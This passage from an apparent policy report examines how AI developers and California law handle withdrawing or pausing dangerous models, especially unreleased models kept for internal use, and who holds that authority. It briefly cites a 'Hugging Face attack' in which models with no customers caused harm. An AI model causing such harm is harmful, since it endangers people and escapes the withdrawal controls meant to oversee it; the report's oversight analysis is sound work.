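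California's law is mainly about disclosure, as CIO Dive noted in its account of OpenAI's document. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it responds to critical safety incidents and which internal governance practices ensure that its procedures are carried out. It must review the framework every year and explain material changes within 30 days. In this report's terms, the law guarantees that a plan has a custodian and a fairly recent text, but it doesn't require a named role or a successor.

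The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promised annual drills and then skipped them could face a penalty. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave drills out of the framework. The law's designers may have expected public criticism to counteract this, and sometimes it will, but few people will notice that a paragraph about drills has been removed from a long document.

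A small addition to either set of rules would deal with most of the problem. Regulators could require each company to tell them, in confidence, who can order a model withdrawn, who takes over when that person is unavailable, and when they last practiced. The company would update its entry whenever one of these people left. Such a list would cost almost nothing to maintain, but regulators would have to read it and occasionally call the people listed, and the offices responsible have staffing problems of their own.

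### Models that only the company uses

Most published fallback plans assume that customers are already using the dangerous model, so that withdrawing it protects the public. That assumption may no longer hold in the situation Mills (2026) describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are arguing about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Some think the problems can be fixed, and others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

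The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to call a reporter. But neither company denied the substance of the sources' claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The Hugging Face attack supports the spokesperson's statement about internal models, since the models responsible had no customers.

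If the companies keep their best models to themselves, they may never face the decision to release, which has so far been the main trigger for a safety review. Someone would instead have to decide whether to keep training a model, or whether thousands of the company's own staff should keep using it. Published rules cover these decisions unevenly. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Google DeepMind reviews some large internal uses. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave its responsible scaling officer a say in training as well as release. California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

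Outsiders are also much less able to help with internal models. When a company withdraws a public model, customers notice within minutes and journalists ask why. If it fails to pause an internal one, only employees know, and several of them told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. California's law protects some of these employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. An OpenAI employee who wants to tell a manager may first have to find out who currently has that responsibility. The chief executive makes the final decision and also has to answer to investors about delays. The directors can overrule that decision only if somebody tells them about it.
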